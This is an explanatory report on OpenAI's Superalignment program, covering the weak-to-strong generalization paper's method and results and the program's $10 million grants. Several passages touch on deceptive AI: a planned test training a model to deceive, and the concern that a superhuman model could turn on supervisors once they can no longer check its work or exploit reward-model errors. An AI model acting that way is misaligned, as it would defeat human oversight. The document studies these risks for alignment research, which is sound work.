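# What the 2023–2024 superalignment push produced: research, recruits and how long they lasted

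## What OpenAI promised in July 2023 and how to judge the results

Superalignment was a research program that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran from July 2023 to May 2024. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the hardest version of that problem, aligning systems much more capable than people, and the company set up an in-house team to solve it. In December 2023 it added $10 million in grants and fellowships for researchers elsewhere. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team within days. Former members, grant holders and people with no tie to OpenAI kept publishing on the same questions. People still disagree about how much the push produced and how much of that would have happened without it.

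### Why human judgment is the weak point

By 2023 the leading developers aligned their chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human review, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model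 scored highly.

It worked very well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

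The training signal in RLHF comes entirely from human judgments. When people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, the reward model learns their mistakes, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards them. OpenAI called this a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF a year before the Superalignment team existed. An evaluator may be unable to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and training then favors answers that please the evaluator over answers that are true. Burns (2023), then a member of the team, gave an example in his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Anyone who reads code can check a program that doubles the number two and prints four. But if a model writes a program too complicated for the reader, the reader can't tell whether it follows the instruction, whether the model's answers about it are true, or whether it is safe to run.

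Even well short of that point, human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, as the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted. People can also judge badly because they lack time, even when they have the ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and the paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that oversight still depends on human judgment, and that evaluators under time pressure make errors that training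 builds into the system. The worry of 2023 has held up, but overload has turned out to be as pressing a problem as the superhuman ability that OpenAI stressed.

### The terms of the announcement

OpenAI published its plan, *Introducing Superalignment*, on July 5, 2023. The company warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human disempowerment or extinction, and that nobody had a way to control it. Its goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by mid-2027. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

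OpenAI's best-known promise was a pledge of computing power, which it worded in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it said it would use the 20% "over the next four years" on superintelligence alignment, with the new team as its "chief basic research bet" and many other teams contributing. Under the second wording, work outside the team could count towards the total. Later that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview for a podcast on AI risk, Leike explained that "secured to date" covered the hardware OpenAI already had plus everything on order. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more machines. Nobody settled the schedule either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its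 computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said it never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or a little at first and much more later. According to Kahn's sources, the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

Even so, the figure was large for its time. Leike thought it was the biggest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly bigger than all the others combined. The staff was small by comparison, with about 20 people in July 2023, perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and probably never more than a hundred. OpenAI especially wanted machine learning experts who had not worked on alignment before, and said in the announcement that this was the time for them "to make the switch".

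### The plan: automate the researchers

The team planned to build what OpenAI called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research, and have many copies of it work out how to align a superintelligence, rather than solve the problem itself. Each generation would help align a somewhat more capable successor. Leike told Filan that he expected AI to take over the research task by task, and that this would bring large gains only once AI did 99% or 99.9% of the work, since the people doing the rest could then produce a hundred or a thousand times as much. The plan called for so much hardware because more chips could run more copies of the automated researcher.

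He also gave rough milestones. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques could make such a system trustworthy. By mid-2026, the system should be mostly finished, leaving a year to use it. At that point, the team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful.

Filan pressed Leike on an obvious circularity in the plan. A system able to do original alignment research has to be inventive, good at planning and well informed about how AI goes wrong. If people can already align such a system, it is unclear what is left for it to solve, and if they can't, it is unclear why they should trust its research. Leike answered that the tasks could be small and self-contained, such as reading a finished paper and proposing the next experiment, so the system need not pursue long-range goals of its own. A person would then judge whether the proposal looked promising. This relies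 on human judgment just where it was expected to fail, but Leike argued that evaluating research is much easier than producing it. The plan depends heavily on that claim. OpenAI had conceded in 2022 that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous without proper alignment. Leike nonetheless put the chance that some version of the plan would work at 85%, up from 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within the four years, which is a considerably harder goal.

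To align the automated researcher, the team needed ways to train it and ways to check it. The main idea for training was scalable oversight, which Leike defined as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. In the simplest version, one model writes code, a second model, the critic, points out a bug, and a person who would have missed the bug can confirm it. In an early OpenAI experiment with summaries, critical comments from a model raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average. Filan worried that a critic might learn to write objections that merely sound good. Leike proposed measuring this by planting a flaw in a piece of work and comparing how often a model can detect it with how often the model mentions it in its critique. A wide gap would mean the critic was leaving out problems it could recognize.

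In the announcement, OpenAI paired scalable oversight with a newer line of work on generalization, or how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise. The team's first paper was about generalization.

The team looked to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to do the checking. Researchers can read every number in a neural network while it runs, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons. Earlier in 2023, Leike and his colleagues had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Most of the explanations were not very good, but the method needed no human labor, so it could be scaled up with more computing power. Leike hoped interpretability might one day serve as a lie detector, but he thought alignment might be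 solvable without it and that interpretability alone would not solve it. The last part of the plan was a rehearsal in which the team would train a model to deceive in pursuit of some harmless aim, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and see whether the checks caught it.

### How to judge the results

OpenAI set a strict test for success, requiring a solution to come with evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem was solved. Nobody has produced that, and OpenAI disbanded the team three years before its deadline. The program failed to meet its goal, but that verdict is not very informative, because a program can miss its target and still leave behind methods that others use and people who know how to use them.

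These results came from three groups, and a single total would be misleading. The in-house team drew OpenAI salaries and could use OpenAI's models. The grant recipients worked at universities and elsewhere with money from the program. The third group took up the team's ideas without receiving anything from it, many of them after reading its first paper. Burns had tried to attract this third group in his talk, promising public code and a problem that needed little computing power and no background in alignment.

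A sensible place to start with each group is its members' publications, which are easy to count but weak evidence. Whether anyone used the work matters more. A citation in an introduction is the weakest sign of use. It means more when another laboratory repeats an experiment or builds on a method, and most when a developer uses the work to train or monitor a released model. Very little research in this field has reached that last stage. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case in which a frontier developer had used scalable oversight protocols in production. A Superalignment paper that no product uses is therefore in the same position as most competing research.

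Another measure is durability, meaning whether people stayed in safety work once the team or the money was gone. Researchers who left OpenAI for safety jobs at other companies count as having stayed, but those who moved to making models more capable do not. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. RLHF began as alignment research, but it made models so much more commercially valuable that, by Leike's account, more than a hundred people at OpenAI outside his team were soon working on it and related improvements.

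The program's counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without it, is the hardest thing to establish. Imagine a doctoral student who has spent a year studying how models learn from wrong labels, and whose adviser has money to pay her until she graduates. In 2024 she wins a grant from OpenAI, adds two paragraphs on superintelligence to her introduction, and publishes in the autumn, thanking the funder. Any list of the program's output will include her paper, but she would have run nearly the same experiments without the grant. OpenAI's money bought perhaps a few months and the two paragraphs. If her adviser's money had run out and she had been about to take a job in online advertising, the program would deserve most of the credit for the same paper. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what she was working on before the award, who else would have paid her, and ideally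 what became of similar applicants whom OpenAI turned down.

The same caution applies to the in-house team. OpenAI's August 2022 description of its alignment research, which Leike co-wrote, already listed three pillars: training on human feedback, training models to assist human evaluators, and training models to do alignment research. Leike told Filan that the new team was basically the old "scalable alignment" half of OpenAI's alignment team under another name. He also said that DeepMind and Anthropic were doing related work, including on scalable oversight and interpretability. Without the announcement, many of the same people would probably have pursued much of the same agenda. The program has a stronger claim to credit for what it added: Sutskever's time and standing, the promise of compute, a recruiting drive aimed at outsiders, and a concentration on automated alignment research that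 Leike did not see at other laboratories. It is harder to tell whether the generalization work would have happened anyway. Burns was already leading it when the team was three weeks old. Leike had originally planned not to rely on that kind of generalization at all, but he said that Sutskever had been raising the question a lot.

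## The weak-to-strong generalization paper of December 2023

OpenAI published the Superalignment team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*, on December 14, 2023, five months after announcing the team. Burns was the first of its twelve authors, who included both of the team's leaders. They wanted to know what happens when people train models smarter than themselves. No such models existed in 2023, and if one had, nobody could have graded its answers. Alignment researchers had mostly worked on theory and toy problems instead, or studied how people supervise existing models, which leaves out the difficulty of supervising a smarter one.

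Burns and his coauthors proposed a setup they could test immediately, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model stands in for the superhuman AI. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how well the large model does after learning from a weaker teacher.

Leike recalled in an essay, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, that he probably would not have come up with this approach, though he quickly saw it was worth pursuing once Burns proposed it. That is decent evidence that the team's existing agenda would not have produced the paper without Burns. It is less clear whether Burns needed the team. Before joining OpenAI, he was a doctoral student at Berkeley and had already published a method for a closely related problem, finding out what language models represent as true without human labels.

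The outcome of the experiment was uncertain. The large model trains only to reproduce the small model's answers, so it might well reproduce the mistakes too. But it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also formed some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. In that case the weak labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, rather than teach it the task. Burns said in his talk that he had held both intuitions at once. When he asked the room what would happen, someone guessed that the large model would get worse.

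### How the experiment works

Take a set of science questions, each paired with a possible answer that is either correct or incorrect. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Train the weak supervisor. The researchers split the training questions in half and finetune a small model on the first half, using the correct labels. (Finetuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task.)
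2. Label the held-out data. The small model predicts the labels for the second half, which it has never seen. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels. On the language tasks they are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
3. Train the strong student. The researchers finetune a large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones.
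4. Train the strong ceiling. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it can do with good supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers grade against the correct labels. If the strong student beats the weak supervisor, the result is weak-to-strong generalization. To measure how much, the paper introduced a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

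PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong ceiling gets 90%. A student that scores 75% has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that scores 84% has a PGR of 0.8. One that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60% and have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR. The 60% and 90% are invented, but they are close to real figures. In a second talk, in February 2024, Burns and his coauthor Pavel Izmailov put a GPT-2-level supervisor at about 62% on the language tasks and GPT-4 at about 90%.

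A high PGR can make a student seem more accurate than it is. The student at 84% still gets 16 questions in 100 wrong, compared with 10 for the ceiling. The ceiling is limited by the large model's own ability, so a student with a PGR of 1 can still get questions wrong, even though weak supervision has not reduced its accuracy.

Burns and his coauthors used a series of OpenAI models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. All were base models, which had been pretrained but had not gone through RLHF. The series did not include OpenAI's released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models, so "GPT-2-level" describes a model's ability. The team developed its methods on the smaller models and held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end, which lowers the risk that it had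 tuned the methods to the test.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. The largest group was 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted into yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess, and the model had to write out the best move. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000.

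The remaining task, reward modeling, was the closest to actual alignment work. The models had to choose between two answers, as a reward model does in RLHF, and the team used OpenAI's private data from training ChatGPT. The human rater's choice counted as the "correct" label. The researchers measured only how often the reward model predicted that choice, and did not use the model to train a chatbot.

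### What plain finetuning recovered

In nearly every combination of task and model size, the large student model outperformed its weak supervisor, even when the researchers only finetuned it on the supervisor's labels. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

The language datasets gave the best results. GPT-4 finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap. PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and it rose as either the supervisor or the student got larger. The rise with student size is encouraging for alignment because a larger difference between supervisor and student did not lower PGR.

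In chess, by contrast, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. It exceeded 40% only when the two models were fairly close in size. Some students did worse than the same large model with no finetuning. The base models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and a bad enough supervisor could evidently undo some of what they had learned.

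On reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Burns said this was arguably the task the team cared about more. The team could not explain why students did so much worse on it than on the language tasks, and listed the question for future research.

### Attempts to close the gap

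The team's most successful method changed the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. In plain finetuning, the loss depends only on how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels. With unlimited data and training time, the student would minimize the loss by copying the supervisor exactly, and PGR would be zero. The student can therefore outperform the supervisor only if it doesn't fully learn to copy it.

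The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term that rewards the student for sticking to its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h)

Here *s* is the probability that the student gives to "yes", *w* is the weak supervisor's probability, and *h* is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. Burns and his coauthors pointed out that this is the same as training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α)*w* + α*h*.

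For example, say the weak supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Plain finetuning pulls the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the student's 90% rounds up to 1, and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student's answer can still differ from the supervisor's. The same arithmetic would preserve a confident mistake, so the method helps only where the student's predictions are better than the supervisor's labels.

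The team started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gave the student time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions started to count. The team also adjusted the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of the examples in each batch came out as "yes". This relies on the researchers having balanced the datasets and is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. Balancing the predictions this way made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

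On the language tasks, the median PGR across datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In its announcement of the paper, which Burns also signed, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 supervised this way by a GPT-2-level model typically performed "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5".

The method did slightly worse than plain finetuning when the student was small. Izmailov said in the February talk with Burns that it hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets. It did not improve reward modeling. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with much smaller open models. It confirmed the basic effect but found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helped, which fits the small gains OpenAI had seen at that scale.

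Good evidence supports the team's explanation of why the confidence loss works. With plain finetuning and a wide gap between the models, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and his coauthors estimated the damage by using the correct labels, which the method is not supposed to have, to pick the best moment to stop training. On the language tasks, this added about 15 points of PGR compared with a stopping rule that used only weak labels. With the confidence loss, it added only about 5 points, so learning the supervisor's mistakes was doing much less damage. Students trained with the loss also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a handful of the best cases, the student matched the correct answers more closely than it matched the labels it had trained on.

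The idea closely resembles a technique that Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio published in 2004 for learning from partly labeled data. Many other standard remedies the team tried, including stronger regularization, averaging the model's weights during training, and losses designed for noisy labels, brought no improvement, although the team did not tune them carefully.

The team had more success in chess with bootstrapping. The researchers used a tiny model to train a slightly larger one, had that model label new puzzles for a larger one still, and reached the biggest model in three steps instead of having the tiny model supervise it directly. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student, where before it had leveled off. This was a small-scale trial of the team's plan to align AI one generation at a time, and the results were mixed. In early experiments, bootstrapping brought only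 small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. The researchers thought this made sense, because a chain of small steps helps most where large steps do badly, and a wider gap between supervisor and student lowered the PGR only in chess.

A third method, unsupervised finetuning, improved reward modeling somewhat. The team suspected that base models don't already represent what makes a good chatbot answer. So before showing the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad answers but not the human ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. Adding the stopping cheat brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, but that cheat only works on tasks with known answers. Some of the conversations may also have contained answers written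 by people or stronger models, which the student could have learned from.

Another experiment suggests that student models learn more from weak labels than their answers show. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the correct answers. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on a base model without finetuning and 78% on a model already finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Weak supervision had made the correct answers easier to find in the activations. However, the probe must itself be trained on correct labels, so it doesn't remove the need for them.

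### How far the analogy holds

Burns and his coauthors named two ways in which their setup might be easier than the real problem. They called one imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, because they learn from human writing. A superhuman model trained on human judgments could therefore learn to predict the human's verdict instead of giving its own. The student models in the experiments had never learned to predict smaller models and were bad at it. To the team's surprise, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This improved the results, but it may not hold with human supervisors.

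The team tested an extreme version of the worry by making the weak supervisor trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's verdict, so the student could match the weak labels just by reading them. Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several datasets.

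Other experiments supported this. In one, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves, since random errors have no pattern to learn. In another, the researchers built a supervisor that used only some of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student barely improved on it. The supervisors in both experiments were equally accurate, so how much a student recovers depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes as well as the number. Human mistakes follow patterns, and language models have been trained on many of them, so the results with easily copied errors are probably a better guide to how human supervision would fare than the headline figures.

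People are also likely to label easy cases correctly and hard ones badly, so the team tried training models on correct labels for easy examples only. In chess, this improved results on the test set overall but not on the hardest puzzles, where the finetuned models did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language examples often did well, so the results again differed between chess and language.

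The paper's other caveat was pretraining leakage. The internet text GPT-4 was trained on almost certainly contains questions much like those in the science dataset, along with answers by competent people, so the strong student may have recovered knowledge it had already seen people display. A superhuman model's most important knowledge could be latent, meaning that no human ever wrote it down for the model to read, and such knowledge might be harder to draw out.

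To check, the team ran a version with images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on two models pretrained only on unlabeled images. AlexNet scored 56.6%. Trained on its labels, one student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Those are PGRs of about 58% and 42%, so weak labels can draw out knowledge that no one demonstrated in a model's pretraining data. (The student with the lower PGR improved more, by 7.6 points against 4.1, so the ratio is best read alongside the scores.) The test rules out leakage as a full explanation of the effect, but people recognize everyday objects easily, so it has little bearing on knowledge that no human has.

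### Two questions from the audience

When Burns previewed the work in December 2023, listeners raised two objections that the paper only partly answers. One was that the weak labels might be unnecessary, because if GPT-4 already knows how to do these tasks, a researcher could prompt it without any finetuning. An audience member suggested that ignoring the weak supervision might give better performance. Burns replied that prompting was competitive for the very largest models, such as GPT-4, but did much worse than finetuning for smaller ones. He added that there were strong reasons to expect prompting to break down in the future, and offered to explain them after the talk.

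Burns and his coauthors measured this on seven of the language datasets by putting five worked examples in the model's prompt. When the examples carried weak labels, the largest students did at least as well as with plain finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. The objection is therefore strongest in the case that made the headlines, GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor. For that pair, part of what looks like learning from a weak teacher is due to the questions being easy for GPT-4.

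In its defense, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. A prompt works by getting the model to continue a text plausibly, so it does best on tasks that resemble something in the training data, and superhuman tasks won't resemble that data. The argument is reasonable, but the paper presents it as an untested conjecture.

Another listener asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as its supervisors intended, since the researchers had correct labels to check against and people supervising a superhuman model would not. Burns thought researchers might be able to estimate the quality of generalization without correct labels by checking how much the training labels constrain the model's behavior. There is some reason to trust a way of generalizing if it is the only one that fits everything the supervisors have told the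 model, but not if several fit and lead to very different predictions. He said that this was mostly future work and that the field needed a better scientific understanding of when such methods succeed.

The second objection is more serious, and Leike largely agreed with it. In his essay, he wrote that using the method on tasks that nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization" that he was not a fan of taking. A superhuman model would probably recognize when its supervisors could no longer check its work, and that would be a natural time for it to turn on them. Leike preferred to combine the method with scalable oversight. For instance, weak-to-strong training could extend people's AI-assisted judgments to new cases. Alternatively, developers could train a model by other means, use a weak-to-strong reward model only to check it, and look closer if the two disagreed.

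### What the authors claimed, and what they left open

Parts of OpenAI's publicity overstated the evidence. OpenAI's announcement opened by saying that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities". That was true for yes-or-no language questions with the confidence loss, but OpenAI acknowledged further down the page that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

Burns and his coauthors were more careful in the paper. They presented their methods as proofs of concept, did not recommend deploying them, and said that none worked in every setting. They claimed that weak-to-strong generalization is common, that simple methods can improve it a good deal, and that researchers could now study a central problem of superalignment by experiment. All of these claims were well supported for the models they used.

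Burns and his coauthors had thinner evidence for their warning about RLHF. In the abstract of the December version, they wrote that such techniques "may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work", but in the list of findings they wrote "will likely". They changed the finding to "may" in the 2024 version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The weaker wording is better because the experiments show that small models are poor supervisors of large ones, especially in reward modeling, and people might be better or worse supervisors.

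The paper also does not test its reward models in reinforcement learning. A reward model with a respectable PGR on a fixed test could still fail once a model trained against it learns to exploit its mistakes. Leike called this an important question that the team had not yet studied. The experiments also did not let models reason in writing before they answered, a simplification that Burns acknowledged in February 2024. Later models came to rely on such reasoning, so the results are dated.

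An appendix listed what else would have to be true for a plan built on these methods to work. Base models would have to be capable without having long-term goals of their own, or they might deceive their supervisors from the start. Concepts such as honesty would have to come naturally to a superhuman model, in a form that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understood. AI progress would have to be gradual enough to leave time to use somewhat superhuman models to finish the research. Burns and his coauthors wrote that they did not consider these assumptions valid by default.

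Even on those assumptions, the method had a limited role. Leike estimated that the team needed to align models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, though he called that figure an educated guess with sizeable error bars. Those models would then work on superintelligence, which he put at more than ten billion times the human-level figure. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover only the first factor of ten. He expected to gain another factor of ten to a hundred because judging work is easier than doing it, and to cover the rest with scalable oversight or other techniques.

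"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also proposed a nearer-term test of progress, which was to align GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. Success would have made alignment simpler and cheaper straight away. The paper said that if findings like these never proved useful with existing models, that would be evidence that the research was on the wrong track.

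## The $10 million in grants and fellowships: terms, recipients and output

On December 14, 2023, the day it published the weak-to-strong paper, OpenAI also announced funding for researchers outside the company. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for technical research on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned and safe, "in partnership with" Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, first among the program's 18 contributors. In a post reproduced on his website, For Our Posterity, under the title *Superalignment Fast Grants*, he wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support.

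### What OpenAI offered

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for the one-year Superalignment Fellowship, which provided $150,000, half for living expenses and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to the field. Its in-house team had been trying to hire such people since July, and through the grants OpenAI could also reach those who preferred to stay at a university.

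OpenAI's list of topics largely followed the team's own agenda. It covered weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability, including the "AI lie detector" that Leike had hoped for. OpenAI also invited work on honesty, new tests, adversarial robustness (whether a model still works on inputs designed to make it fail) and chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer).

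OpenAI attached few conditions to the money. It wanted a brief email every quarter and expected recipients to make their results public when the grant ended. It hoped to pay the computing half of the fellowship directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to spend it. The fellowship would initially last one year, and OpenAI hoped to continue it if things went well. Recipients would also join a Slack workspace with OpenAI researchers and other alignment researchers, and OpenAI planned to hold office hours. A newcomer to the field might have valued that access as much as the money, but it depended on people at OpenAI having time for it, and OpenAI dissolved the team three months after the application deadline.

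Light reporting suits a fast program, but it makes the results hard to trace. The quarterly emails went to OpenAI, so anyone else has to work out what the money funded from tax filings, university publicity and the recipients' own papers.

A few days before the program launched, Burns previewed the paper and promised $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on it over the following year. Shortly before or after the launch, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved their money into the grants. A prize goes to whoever produces the best result, including someone who never asked for support, and the funder knows exactly what it is paying for. But it doesn't help a student who can't afford to start. Grants were the better choice for attracting newcomers, though they made it harder to say afterwards what OpenAI had paid for.

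The $10 million could fund at most five grants of the maximum size, 66 fellowships, or 100 grants of the minimum size.

### 2,700 applicants and 50 awards

OpenAI set an application deadline of February 18, 2024, and promised decisions within four weeks of it. It funded 50 of 2,700 applicants, or fewer than 2%, according to a *Research Highlight* by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a computer science graduate school, profiling one of its professors. If the program spent its whole $10 million budget on them, the average award was $200,000.

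Those numbers are the best evidence that the announcement reached people. Perhaps 30 people worked on the Superalignment team at the end of 2023, and within ten weeks 2,700 had applied for money to work on the same problems. Some applicants were surely established researchers rewording existing projects, so the figure is a better measure of demand for funding than of how many people the announcement persuaded to take up alignment.

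Reviewing 2,700 applications in four weeks meant assessing almost a hundred a day, including weekends. OpenAI had expected a large response and asked people to keep the main application short, telling them that "concrete, clear, and concise wins the day". Such a quick process probably favored people whose track record a reviewer could judge at a glance, which fits poorly with the aim of finding newcomers. However, someone new to alignment can be well known in another part of machine learning.

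### How much came from Schmidt

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how it and Schmidt divided the cost. The best available evidence is in the public annual tax returns of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists $5,023,159 in contributions to the nonprofit, compared with $1,611 in 2022 and $4,433 in 2024. A single gift of about $5 million, half the program's total, would explain the jump. The public copy of the return omits the donor's name and the amount. The timing and size are consistent with a gift from Schmidt but don't prove he made one, and he could have paid for more of the program another way.

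If the gift was Schmidt's, OpenAI's own share was at most about $5 million. The nonprofit's spending also suggests this. In 2024 it paid out $4.9 million in superalignment grants, slightly less than it had received in contributions in 2023. The nonprofit may plausibly have passed Schmidt's half on to universities, while OpenAI paid for the rest of the awards from elsewhere in the company.

### The institutions that received grants

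There is no official list of winners. The closest thing to one is OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, in which the nonprofit had to itemize its grants to US organizations. It described 14 of the payments as a "Superalignment Research Grant":

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
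| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| TTIC | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan (first payment) | $170,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| University of Michigan (second payment) | $102,000 |
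| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

The payments account for about half of the promised $10 million, and for 65% of everything the nonprofit gave away that year. (It also gave $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety and $1 million for a separate AI Safety Fund, but neither was described as a superalignment grant.)

Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the money, and the five universities that received the most got 68%. The median payment was $215,000. No institution received close to the $2 million maximum, and the larger sums may each combine awards to several labs. Twelve of the thirteen recipients are universities or research institutes. The exception is EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that began as an online community of volunteers.

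Most of the 50 awards are missing from this list. The nonprofit reported no grants of more than $5,000 to individuals in the United States in 2024, and none to organizations or individuals abroad. It had reported all of these kinds of grant in 2023, so if OpenAI paid fellows directly, as it had hoped to, or funded anyone overseas, the money came from another part of the company.

Subtracting the 14 payments in the table leaves about 36 awards and $5.1 million, or roughly $140,000 each. That is close to the $150,000 value of a fellowship, so a large majority of the remaining winners may have been graduate students. This estimate assumes that OpenAI spent the full $10 million, that each payment was one award and that TTIC's count of awards is right. The table may also include a few fellowships, since Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000.

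### Whether the money outlived the team

Recipients learned of their awards in about April 2024, and both of the team's leaders had left by mid-May. The grant program could easily have been neglected during the upheaval, especially because the mentorship it promised depended on the people who were leaving.

OpenAI's nonprofit had paid most or all of the university grants by the end of 2024. Its return for that year doesn't date the payments, but it lists total year-end liabilities of $616,733. Even if all of that was unpaid superalignment money, at least $4.3 million had been paid. Some of the money was almost certainly paid after the team closed, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to pay 13 institutions within a few weeks of choosing them. This is a better record than the one Kahn reported for the computing pledge.

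The fellowship seems to have fared worse. There is no public sign that OpenAI renewed it after the first year or invited a second group of students to apply. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 and described it as a new pilot program. A one-year award is short for a doctoral student, who may need most of that time to learn a new field and get a first paper through review. Without renewal, fellows depended on an adviser or another funder to stay in alignment.

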